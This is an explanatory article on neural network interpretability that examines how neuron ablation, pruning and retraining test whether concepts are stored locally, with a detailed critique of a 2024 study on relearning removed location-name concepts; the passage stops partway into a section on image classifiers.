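# Where neural networks store concepts: what removing neurons and relearning show

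## How removal and relearning test where a concept is stored

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on through another set of weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. A trained language model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", although nobody wrote that knowledge in by hand. Whatever makes this possible lies somewhere in the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them.

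Researchers look for where a network stores a concept in two main ways. In ablation, they switch off the neurons that seem to carry the concept, usually by setting their outputs to zero, and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons (a random control). Permanent removal is usually called pruning. In relearning, they retrain a network that has lost a concept and measure how fast the concept comes back. The field uses "concept" loosely to cover a category such as location names, a single fact such as the capital of Ireland, or a whole body of knowledge, so long as the network's behaviour depends on it.

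Both methods test localisation, the claim that a small, identifiable set of weights stores the concept. The rival view is distributed storage, in which the concept depends on many weights that each also serve many other concepts.

### Neurons and value vectors

Most of the language models in these experiments are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between the words of a text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position in the text at a time. The feed-forward part takes in a vector (a list of numbers) $x$ and computes

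$$h=\sigma(Wx),\qquad o=Vh=\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i\,v_i .$$

$W$ and $V$ are tables of weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$, the $i$-th column of $V$, is that neuron's value vector. The output $o$ is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, and the input determines only how much of each is added. Some models add constant terms to both steps. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes these terms and gives the usual number of neurons, $d$, as four times the length of $x$. A model with vectors of 768 numbers would have 3,072 neurons in each layer.

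The sum suggests reading the layer as a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a neuron's incoming weights act as a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that its value vector represents the words likely to follow that pattern. On this reading, a concept would be stored in the neurons whose value vectors promote it. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) describes similar earlier work by Dai and colleagues, in which amplifying a few "knowledge neurons" made "Dublin" a more probable answer to the question about Ireland.

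Ablating neuron $j$, or switching it off, changes the layer's output from $o$ to $o-h_jv_j$. This has no effect on a text where the neuron was inactive, but where it was active, every later layer receives a slightly different vector. The formula holds for any feed-forward layer, even an untrained one with random weights, so only experiments can show whether concepts split neatly into neurons as the output does.

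### Four things "stored here" can mean

Saying that some weights store a concept can mean that the concept fails without them. Ablation tests this directly by removing the weights, but a failure doesn't show that they are specific to that concept. For example, a language model needs the tables that turn words into vectors and back, and without them it would fail on every concept, including Dublin. Chang and colleagues leave those tables out of their search for this reason.

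Researchers usually also require specificity, meaning that removal harms the target concept and spares the rest. Sufficiency is a separate criterion, which weights meet if their activity produces the concept even when the rest of the network lacks the cue for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, test sufficiency by replacing "France" in a question about its capital with placeholder characters. They then copy in the activations that the chosen components had on the intact question and check whether the model again answers "Paris".

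Their study searched for components with all three properties. For each fact, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads (the units of the attention part) that was necessary, sufficient and specific. They then tested the masks on wordings the search had not used. In one 7-billion-parameter model, on facts about countries' official languages, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the target fact by 29% to 89%, depending on the question format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. Copying the activations into the corrupted question recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

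This is localisation in a limited sense, because each set served one fact in one format. The components used to answer an open question about a country's language differed from those used to answer a multiple-choice question about the same language. Elhelo and colleagues also warn that a sufficient set may not contain the whole fact, since other weights may contribute in ways the masks don't capture.

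To store a concept in the strongest sense, the weights must be the only place where the network could hold it, or from which anyone could erase it. None of the three other properties implies this. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) confined new knowledge to a known tenth of a model's value vectors. They then tried to make the model forget it by changing either those vectors or another random tenth. Both worked about equally well, so knowing exactly where training put something may not make it easier to remove.

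In practice, a neuron can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, and a method that scores neurons for a concept may pick out neurons that fit none of them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' scoring method on a different language model and zeroed the 20 top-ranked neurons for each prompt. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. The method picked out mostly the same neurons whether the answer was Paris or Jupiter, and the paper concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. By contrast, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in early layers whose suppression makes a model fail on facts about one particular person or thing. Often, artificially activating a single such neuron is enough to steer the model to the right facts. This holds for a substantial subset of the entities tested.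 Even so, the paper calls these neurons access points. A neuron can be necessary, specific and sufficient for reaching a body of facts even if the facts themselves are stored later in the network.

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) borrow their criteria from brain research, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory. Besides necessity, sufficiency and specificity, they require reactivation, which means that the trace must reproduce the internal states that go with the memory. For the concept "cat" in an image classifier, they look for a part of the weights that can be subtracted to remove cat recognition without affecting the other nine classes. They subtract a component of the weight tables in every layer, not a set of neurons, and compute it from the network's activity on cats and on everything else. Such a trace can be specific in its effects and still be spread over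 nearly all the weights, so evidence against cat neurons is not necessarily evidence against a separable cat trace.

### Localised and distributed storage, from rats to networks

Psychologists asked the same question about brains long before neural networks existed. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze, injured parts of their cortex, and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one experiment that included 19 rats with injuries to between 14% and 50% of the cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that in some of his experiments memory loss was proportional to the size of the injury and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location.

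Lashley saw two possible explanations. The cells that carry the habit might be specialised but scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or there might be no specialised cells. He came to favour distribution, but according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his 1950 summary held that memories are distributed *within functional areas* of the cortex.

A surgical lesion removes adjacent tissue, so it would affect scattered specialised cells and unspecialised cells in much the same way. In a neural network, unlike in the rat experiments, researchers can switch off any combination of neurons, however far apart. A concept can therefore count as localised in a network even if the neurons that store it are not neighbours.

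If storage is localised, removing the right few neurons should destroy the concept and leave the rest of the network's behaviour nearly intact, while removing the same number of random neurons should have almost no effect. If storage is fully distributed, the damage should follow Lashley's rule, growing with the number of neurons removed and hardly depending on which ones they are.

Removal tests can mislead when a network stores a concept redundantly. If two separate sets of neurons can each produce the concept alone, removing either set does no visible harm, and a researcher who tries only one will wrongly conclude that it plays no part in the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that transformers usually have more parameters than they need and can represent the same information in many components. For that reason,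 it treats localisation as a useful starting point rather than a complete explanation.

### Twenty neurons in a thousand

The number of neurons removed strongly affects how much a comparison with random neurons can reveal. Suppose 20 of a layer's 1,000 neurons carry a concept, and a scoring method ranks those 20 at the top. A targeted cut removes the $n$ highest-ranked neurons. On average, a random cut of $n$ neurons removes $n\times 20/1000$ of the concept's neurons and shares $n^2/1000$ neurons with the targeted cut.

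| Neurons removed | Concept's neurons hit by random cut | Concept's neurons hit by targeted cut | Other neurons hit by targeted cut | Neurons in both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 480 | 250 |
| 900 | 18 | 20 | 880 | 810 |

With a cut of 20 neurons, the contrast between targeted and random removal is about as sharp as it can be. The targeted cut removes all 20 of the concept's neurons and no others, while about two in three random cuts remove none of them. A targeted cut of 500 still removes all 20, but it also removes 480 neurons that do other things. A random cut of 500 removes about 10 of the 20, and half of the neurons it removes are also in the targeted cut.

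Suppose instead that all 1,000 neurons in the layer carry an equal share of the concept. If damage adds up, removing any 20 neurons loses 2% of the concept, and removing any 500 loses 50%. A targeted cut of 20 therefore separates the two cases more clearly (100% lost against 2%) than a targeted cut of 500 (100% against 50%). A random cut of any given size loses the same amount on average in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. Its purpose is to show how much a targeted cut would lose if the ranking were no better than chance.

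In practice, the damage from removing neurons is seldom additive. A network that has lost half its neurons may fail at everything. Removing the top-ranked half and removing a random half then both leave the concept at zero, and the comparison is uninformative. Or the concept may survive on 10 of its 20 neurons, so that removing a random half looks harmless and the contrast looks stronger than the arithmetic suggests. A large cut is also a weak test of the ranking. When 500 neurons are removed, a method that ranks the 20 neurons anywhere in the top half does exactly as well as one that ranks them first. Success at that size shows that the ranking carries some information about the concept, but not that the method has found the neurons.

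Small cuts, on the other hand, can hide the fact that a concept is localised. If 20 neurons store the concept and the method ranks only 12 of them in its top 20, removing that top 20 leaves 8 that may preserve the concept, and the researcher would then see little damage. It is sensible to try cuts of several sizes and measure what else the network loses with each.

The same calculation gives a baseline for overlap between two sets of neurons. *Darkness Visible* compared the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt with a group of 27 routing neurons, in a layer of 3,072 neurons. If the 20 were picked at random, $20\times 27/3072$, or about 0.18, of them would be in the routing group on average. The actual average was 7.3.

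### Savings, and why they need a control

Relearning as a measure is older than Lashley's rats. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, experimenting on himself, memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. The work saved the second time was his measure of what had remained. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write it as

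$$Q=\frac{L-L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the time needed to learn the list at first and $L_t$ the time needed to relearn it after a delay $t$. Savings of 1 mean that nothing was lost, and savings of 0 that relearning took as long as learning. In the experiments that Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, published in 1885, savings fell to about a half after an hour and a third after a day, and were still about a fifth after a month.

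Savings can reveal a trace that other tests miss. In another series of tests, Ebbinghaus read lists a fixed number of times and learned them fully the next day. He no longer recognised lists he had read only 8 or 16 times. Yet while six comparable lists he had never seen took him 1,270 seconds to learn, six of these lists took 1,167 seconds after 8 readings and 1,078 after 16.

That last figure is the important one for networks. Ebbinghaus needed a comparison with unseen lists because he had not fully learned these lists the first time, but the comparison also helps separate memory of a list from general skill at memorising. Murre and Chessa point out that people memorise nonsense syllables faster with practice, so some of the time saved on an old list may come from general skill. This problem is worse in networks. Suppose a network first learned some facts in 1,000 training steps and relearns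 them in 200. The savings seem to be 80%. But if a comparable network never trained on those facts (the never-trained control) learns them in 250 steps, because it has already learned the language and the question format, then only 50 steps can be due to the earlier learning, and the savings are 20%.

According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced relearning to neural network research in 1989, in work on how networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to one version of a small language model. A control version was trained on the same names, possible answers and sentence patterns, but never on the pairings of names with answers. Both versions then trained on about 3,000 unrelated facts, which made the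 first version partly forget the pairings, before both were trained on the original pairings. The first version learned them faster than the control in all three runs. Compared with learning facts the model had never seen, relearning took about 18% fewer training updates. A third version, which had learned a wrong answer to each question, had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the questions does not seem to explain the result. The first version still favoured the right answers when relearning began. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but Zhou makes no claim about what happens after complete forgetting.

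This kind of saving in relearning time also doesn't show where the trace was stored. To find out, researchers have to combine relearning with removal, as in experiments that prune location-name neurons from small language models and then retrain the models. If the concept was localised and the pruning removed all of it, the network must relearn the concept from scratch in other neurons, which should take about as long as it takes a never-trained control with the same number of neurons removed. If storage was distributed, most of the trace remains in the surviving weights and relearning should be quick. Retraining on some of the lost items may then restore others too, because the same weights store both.

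Quick relearning is evidence against the claim that the removed neurons were the only place where anything of the concept remained, provided the control relearns more slowly. It does not prove that the concept was distributed, because a network would also relearn quickly if the cut missed a few of the concept's neurons or if there was a redundant copy elsewhere. The removed neurons may still have been necessary, since the network failed at the concept when they were removed.

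## Pruning location-name neurons from small language models and retraining them

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to find names in news text, zeroed the half of each model's neurons that ranked highest for place names, and retrained the models. Performance returned nearly or fully to its old level within two passes through the training data. They concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons that had previously responded to similar things. But pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the location neurons, and much of the apparent movement comes from how they measured it.

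### The task and the three models

The task was named entity recognition, in which a model marks every name in a text and assigns it a type. The data came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of Reuters news stories in which names are labelled as persons, locations, organisations or miscellaneous. Its English training set has 14,987 sentences, and about 30% of the names in them are locations.

All three models had already learned from large amounts of general text. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters (weights) and takes in a whole sentence at once. DistilGPT2 has 82 million and reads from left to right, so it has to label "Washington" before it reaches the later words that would show whether this is a city or a president. Lo and colleagues say the third model, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters, but their results list 12 layers, and the GPT-2 of that size has 48. Twelve layers matches the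 smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further on this one task) for three epochs, or passes through the training data.

They scored the models by precision $P$, the fraction of the names marked by the model that are correct, and recall $R$, the fraction of the true names that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

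It is 1 for a perfect model and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0.

### Ranking the neurons and cutting half of them

To find the location neurons, Lo and colleagues used a ranking method from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. The usual approach at the time was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a word from the network's activations, and to rank neurons by how much the probe relied on them. Antverg and Belinkov's method does without a probe, so they called it "probeless". It takes the average activation of every neuron over all words with a given label $z$, which gives a vector $q(z)$, and compares these averages between labels. In the version that Lo and colleagues used, the scores for concept $z$ are

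$$r(z)=\sum_{z'\neq z}\left|\,q(z)-q(z')\,\right| .$$

The words had only two labels, "location" and "everything else", so a neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activation on place names and its average on other words. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, as does a neuron with those averages reversed. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every word scores 0, however much the network depends on it.

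The ranking does find relevant neurons. When Antverg and Belinkov applied it to a multilingual version of BERT, the top 100 neurons (out of 768) for singular and plural in Spanish shared 70 members with the top 100 in French. Two random sets of that size would share about 13. When they changed the activations of top-ranked neurons, those from the probeless ranking affected the model's predictions more than those from two probe-based rankings did. But the probeless ranking also picked neurons that the model used for other properties. They also warned more generally that a neuron can carry information about a property without the model using that information.

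Lo and colleagues changed Antverg and Belinkov's method by ranking the neurons of all layers in a single list, rather than one layer at a time.

The "neurons" in this experiment also differ from the feed-forward neurons described earlier. Their numbering implies 768 per layer, the length of the vector that each layer passes to the next. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 each have six transformer layers, plus an embedding layer (numbered 0) that turns words into vectors. That makes $7\times768=5{,}376$ neurons, and the experiment pruned the top half, about 2,690. To prune them, Lo and colleagues multiplied the model's weights by a table of ones and zeros, with zeros for the selected neurons. They don't specify which of a layer's several weight tables this covered, so the pruning may not have been complete. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received. If the pruning removed only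 a layer's own contribution to a position in that vector, the contributions from earlier layers would remain.

### What the cuts destroyed

Lo and colleagues retrained the pruned models on the same data for eight epochs. The first three rows of the table are averages over three runs and cover all four types of name. The other rows come from their appendix.

| Model, neurons removed, names scored | Before | After cut | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs | 8 epochs |
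|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons, all names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons, all names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons, all names | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.436 | 0.453 |
| DistilBERT, location neurons, locations only | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
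| DistilBERT, person neurons, all names | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| DistilBERT, person neurons, persons only | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.949 |

Removing DistilBERT's location neurons damaged its recognition of names in general, not just locations. Its overall F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034, which Lo and colleagues take as confirmation that they removed the most important neurons. If the model had lost every location and nothing else, its recall would have fallen by about 30% and its overall F1 to about 0.77. In fact, recognition of locations fell by 95% and recognition of names in general by 96%. Removing the person neurons instead left almost the same overall F1, 0.037.

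After its location neurons were pruned, DistilBERT had a recall of 0.147 and a precision of 0.019, so about 98 of every 100 names it marked were wrong. If these figures refer to the CoNLL-2003 test set, which has 5,648 names among 46,435 words and punctuation marks, the model marked roughly 44,000 names, labelling nearly everything as a name. That indicates general damage to the model rather than just the loss of location names.

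Lo and colleagues removed random neurons as a control only in DistilGPT2. Their DistilBERT result therefore shows that the model needs this half of its neurons, but not whether removing a different half of the same size would have broken it in the same way. Their tables give no F1 scores for GPT-2.

### Why random pruning did more damage

In DistilGPT2, removing the location neurons lowered F1 by 0.049, about 11% of the original score. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.224, or 51%. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.014 after pruning).

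Lo and colleagues write that this is expected, because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts that the task needs. That explanation seems backwards, since removing neurons that matter less to the task should do less harm.

As in the example with 1,000 neurons, about half of the neurons in a random cut of this size are also in the targeted cut. The rest come from the bottom half of the ranking, and the random cut can only do more damage if they include something that the task needs. If we assume, as a rough guide, that damage is additive, the random cut lowers the score by half of the 0.049 drop from removing the top half plus half of the drop from removing the bottom half. For the total to be 0.224, removing the bottom half would have to lower the score by about 0.40, nearly the model's entire score. Pruning the bottom half and retraining would be a simple way to check this,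 but Lo and colleagues don't report such a test.

General-purpose neurons could well be concentrated in that bottom half of the ranking, because a neuron that helps the network process every word, and is about equally active on all of them, gets a low score for any concept.

The embedding layer may be an example of this. It holds at most 1% of DistilGPT2's top-ranked location neurons, so the targeted cut left it almost intact. A random cut across all seven layers would remove about half of it and pass damaged input to every later layer. Damage to the embedding layer might also explain why the two models reacted so differently to the location cut. In DistilBERT, that layer held about 12% of the top-ranked neurons, so the cut removed some 330 of its 768 neurons, and the model's performance collapsed. This is only a correlation across two models that also differ in other ways.

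A more extreme possibility is that the whole model depends on a few neurons or weights and random cuts tend to hit them. Graphcore Research's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of a research paper with the same title, describes single weights of this kind in a range of open language models. Deleting these "super weights" often reduced question answering to near chance, and most models had just one. Ceramic AI's *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill* describes a similar effect in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel feed-forward blocks (experts) and use only a few of them for each word. Removing three "super experts" stops one such model from producing coherent text. These experts hold about 0.046% of the model's weights, whereas three super weights would be about 0.00000001%.

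Every concept depends on a weight like this, so a random cut that happened to include it would greatly reduce performance, even though the weight isn't specific to any one concept. But this probably isn't the whole explanation for DistilGPT2. A random half has a 50% chance of including any particular neuron. If one neuron were responsible and each run used a new random set, there would be only a one in eight chance that all three runs removed it. A run that missed it should have scored visibly better, but the scores after random pruning were too close together for that. Ten or twenty critical neurons would fit the results better, since nearly every random half would include several of them, but it is unknown whether DistilGPT2 has any.

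The ranking could also have picked neurons that respond to place names but that the model does not need. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the highly selective units that probes had identified as most important in neural networks caused only small losses in performance, and only in some cases. DistilGPT2's 11% loss after the removal of half its neurons looks similar. Some examples Lo and colleagues give to validate their ranking also raise doubts. The five words that most strongly activated one neuron with the maximum score were "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". A neuron with a lower score of 0.810 had a more convincing list, which included "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian".

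DistilGPT2's low starting score makes these results harder to interpret. It scored 0.434, less than half of DistilBERT's score, so it may never have learned much of a location concept. The low score doesn't explain why removing random neurons did more harm than removing location neurons, because the random removal showed that the score could still drop a lot.

The comparison uses F1 on all names, so it doesn't show how well DistilGPT2 still recognised locations, and the tables give location scores only for DistilBERT. If the targeted cut had made DistilGPT2 miss every location and changed nothing else, its recall would have fallen from 0.483 to about 0.34, and its overall F1 to about 0.36. The actual F1 was 0.385. The small loss is therefore compatible with a large loss on locations and little on other names, as a localised concept would predict, but it is equally compatible with a small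 loss on every type of name. The result does rule out that the top-ranked half of DistilGPT2 was the half that mattered most for recognising names in general. Testing whether it mattered most for locations would require location scores after both cuts.

### Did place names move to earlier layers?

To follow the concept during retraining, Lo and colleagues sorted all neurons by the probeless ranking, divided the list into groups of 100 and gave each group a saliency score based on its position, with 1.0 for the top group. They then compared which layers held the neurons scoring above 0.5 before pruning and after retraining. In DistilBERT, layer 6 had the largest share of these neurons before pruning (22.1%), but its share fell to 9.0% after retraining, when layer 4 had the largest (20.1%). In GPT-2, these neurons were more common in later layers before pruning and were spread roughly evenly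 after retraining. Lo and colleagues describe this as the concept relocating to earlier layers.

However, saliency is a rank, so removing the top half of the neurons changes the rank of those that remain. A neuron just below the cut becomes the most salient one left, and its saliency rises from about 0.5 to 1.0 even if its response to place names hasn't changed. Layers that held many of the top-ranked neurons also have few neurons left that could be salient.

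GPT-2's figures are detailed enough to estimate how many of a layer's remaining neurons were salient after retraining. Lo and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of each layer's unpruned neurons, but each column adds up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the salient neurons in the model. The decimals correspond to totals of 4,600 salient neurons before pruning and 2,300 after retraining. Layer 11 had 11.4% of the 4,600, or 524 neurons. If pruning removed all of these, it left 244 of the layer's 768 neurons, and 177 of those 244 were salient after retraining. The table gives the same calculation for several layers.

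| GPT-2 layer | Share of all salient neurons, before | Share of all salient neurons, after | Salient part of the layer, before | Salient part of the layer's surviving neurons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 6.0% | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 50% | 53% |
| 7 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 58% | 59% |
| 9 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64% | 62% |
| 11 | 11.4% | 7.7% | 68% | 73% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 5% | 35% |

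Up to layer 11, the pattern among surviving neurons is almost the same as before. Later layers still respond more distinctively to place names than earlier ones, and they have a smaller share of the salient neurons only because pruning removed so many of theirs. The only large change is in layer 12, where the proportion of salient neurons rose from 5% to 35%. This shift is towards the output, the opposite of what Lo and colleagues concluded.

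For DistilGPT2, the two columns of the printed table seem to be swapped. The model has 5,376 neurons, so about 2,700 should have a saliency above 0.5 before pruning and about 1,300 after it. The percentages in the "base model" column correspond to whole numbers of neurons out of 1,300, while those in the "pruned and retrained" column correspond to whole numbers out of 2,700, which is more neurons than survived pruning. The "retrained" column also closely matches the base model in the table for the random control. If the columns are switched, the last layer's share of salient neurons rises from 7.8% to 25.8% instead of falling from 25.8% to 7.8%, which better matches the rising saliency in layers 5 and 6 described in a figure caption.

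After random pruning, the last layer's share rose similarly, from 7.0% to 28.3%. Random pruning removes about the same number of neurons from every layer, so the re-ranking cannot explain this rise, and something about the last layer did change. This change occurred whether or not the pruning targeted place names. Perhaps it reflects the eight extra epochs of training on labels, since the last layer is the one that feeds the model's answers. Giving an unpruned model the same extra training would test that.

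DistilBERT provides the strongest evidence of movement to earlier layers, but re-ranking accounts for a good part of the shift. If its percentages mean the same thing as GPT-2's, pruning left roughly 175 neurons in layer 6 and 405 in layer 4, or 6.5% and 15% of all survivors. If salient neurons were spread at random over the survivors, these layers would have held 6.5% and 15% of the salient neurons. They actually held 9.0% and 20.1%, so the survivors in both layers were more salient than average. According to Lo and colleagues' caption, the most salient neurons were still in the later layers after retraining. They list the five most salient neurons of one model after two epochs, and by their numbering four are in layer 6 and one is in layer 5.

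The results for person names show the same thing. Before pruning, mean saliency was 0.559 in layer 5, 0.610 in layer 6, and lower in every other layer. After retraining, it was 0.759 in layer 3, 0.797 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.872 in layer 6. The gap between middle and late layers may have narrowed, but the order of the layers barely changed. A general rise is expected when the top half of a ranking is removed.

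Even the starting distribution is open to doubt, because the single list compares raw activations from different layers. In GPT-type models, each layer adds to the vector it receives, so activations tend to grow with depth, and larger activations produce larger differences between averages. Part of the rise in saliency from GPT-2's first layer to its eleventh may come from this growth rather than from where the model handles place names. Ranking each layer separately, as Antverg and Belinkov did, avoids this problem.

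### Did neurons with similar meanings take over?

Lo and colleagues also interpret their results to mean that the concept returned in neurons already "primed" for it. For each neuron, they took the five words that accounted for most of the variation in its activation, before pruning and again after retraining. They converted both sets of words into vectors with Word2Vec, which gives words with related meanings similar vectors. They then averaged each set and measured the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They counted anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

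Some neurons changed in a way that fits the idea that related neurons relearn a removed concept. One responded most strongly to the surnames "Wilcox", "Clintons", "Navarro", "Peterson" and "Wallis" at first, and to "Straits", "Town", "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague" after two epochs of retraining. Surnames and place names are both proper names, so this is a plausible example of a related neuron coming to represent place names. But another of the most salient neurons had at first responded most strongly to "106", "Homer", "39", "Says" and "57", which have no obvious connection to places.

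Lo and colleagues' main example of a neuron that combines old and new meanings is neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT. Its top words were originally "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". "Damascus" and "Nuremberg" appeared only temporarily. Most of the final words are adjectives of nationality or region, which CoNLL-2003 classes as miscellaneous names, not locations. It therefore isn't clear that this neuron relearned the concept that pruning was meant to remove.

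The evidence for priming is weak. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 regardless of how salient they were for place names after retraining, so similarity did not distinguish the neurons that took over the concept from those that did not. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency did tend to have high similarity. But in the experiment with person names, mean similarity after eight epochs was 0.925 in the embedding layer, 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6, even though layers 5 and 6 were among the layers with the highest mean saliency. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing definite links between similarity and relearning. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that their findings demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons, but they changed "demonstrates" to "suggests" in the abstract published at the ACL conference in August 2024.

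A neuron with high scores on both measures may also have responded to place names from the start. If it ranked just below the pruning cutoff, it would survive, rise to the top of the new ranking and keep many of its old top words. In that case, part of the concept would have been in the surviving half all along rather than moving there.

Lo and colleagues also pruned the top half of DistilBERT's neurons for three narrower concepts, the United States, Mexico and Canada, and then looked for the broader concept of North America after retraining. Saliency for North America ended between 0.45 and 0.65 in most layers, with a large drop in layer 6 and a large rise in layer 5. They call the recovery limited. But saliency only ranks neurons relative to each other, so it cannot show whether the model as a whole holds more or less information about North America than before.

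### What the retraining taught

Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the full CoNLL-2003 training set, which has 7,140 labelled locations, so they taught the whole task again, place names included. The concept's return shows that the remaining half of the network can learn it, but not that this half had retained anything. The recovery is perhaps unsurprising, since image networks also recover after random pruning.

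The speed of recovery could show whether the models retained some of their earlier learning, but Lo and colleagues don't report the comparisons needed to tell. Recovery took two epochs, or about 3,750 updates of 8 sentences each, which is two-thirds of the roughly 5,600 updates the models originally took to learn the task. The paper gives no scores from partway through that original training, so the savings can't be calculated. Lo and colleagues also didn't test a DistilBERT with the same neurons zeroed but no previous training on the task. If that control also reached about 0.915 after two epochs, the savings would be zero.

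The paper compares how quickly models recover from concept-neuron pruning and random pruning, and concludes that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. After two epochs, DistilGPT2 had recovered all the performance it lost from location-neuron pruning, but only half of what it lost from random pruning. However, random pruning had done over four times as much damage, and the randomly pruned model gained more in absolute terms over those two epochs (0.111 against 0.069).

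DistilGPT2 also ended with a higher score than it started with, 0.507 against 0.434. Lo and colleagues suggest that pruning and relearning might improve performance. A simpler explanation is that three epochs had not been enough for DistilGPT2, and the unpruned model would also have improved with another eight. If so, part of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. Training an unpruned copy for as long would test this.

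It is also uncertain whether the pruned neurons stayed off, because Lo and colleagues mention no step that keeps the zeroed weights at zero during retraining. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron and the error that reaches the receiving neuron. If pruning zeroed only a neuron's incoming weights, errors could still reach it through its outgoing weights, and the incoming weights would start to grow back. If pruning also zeroed the outgoing weights and the neuron had no constant term, all of these weights would stay at zero. Two details suggest that the pruned neurons did stay off, though the method as described doesn't guarantee it. A caption in the appendix describes pruned neurons as ones that do not activate, and the counts of salient neurons after retraining fit a ranking of only the unpruned neurons.

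A model can also recover without restoring the removed parts. In *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher deleted a single weight from OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and its performance collapsed. Training a very small patch then recovered about 93% of the lost performance without simply relearning the deleted weight. A model that regains a function after pruning may likewise be performing it in a new way.

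One can separate retained knowledge from new teaching by leaving the concept out of the retraining data. UnitTestStudio's *LLM Unlearning*, a software project that uses the same kind of ranking, prunes GPT-2's neurons (20% in its example configuration) and then retrains the model on conversations from which the user has removed every sentence containing the concept. If the model recovered place names, the retraining could not have taught them directly. The project's description reports no results.

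No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment by Lo and colleagues. The closest follow-up, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tests for the same kind of recovery in language models trained on corrupted data and then retrained on the original data. It did not remove any neurons, so it cannot settle whether the location neurons in DistilGPT2 mattered less than random ones.

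## Removing selective units from image classifiers and larger language models

Lo and colleagues removed half of each network at once. Earlier experiments on image classifiers usually removed far less, often a single unit, and their results seemed to conflict on whether units that respond to one concept matter. Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, in which a unit is a filter, a small table of weights that the network applies at every position in an image to detect one pattern. Ablating the unit sets its output to zero at every position.

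### One class or all classes

Researchers had found many units that respond mainly to one kind of image, and it seemed natural that a classifier would depend on them most. To test this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

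where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on ships and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

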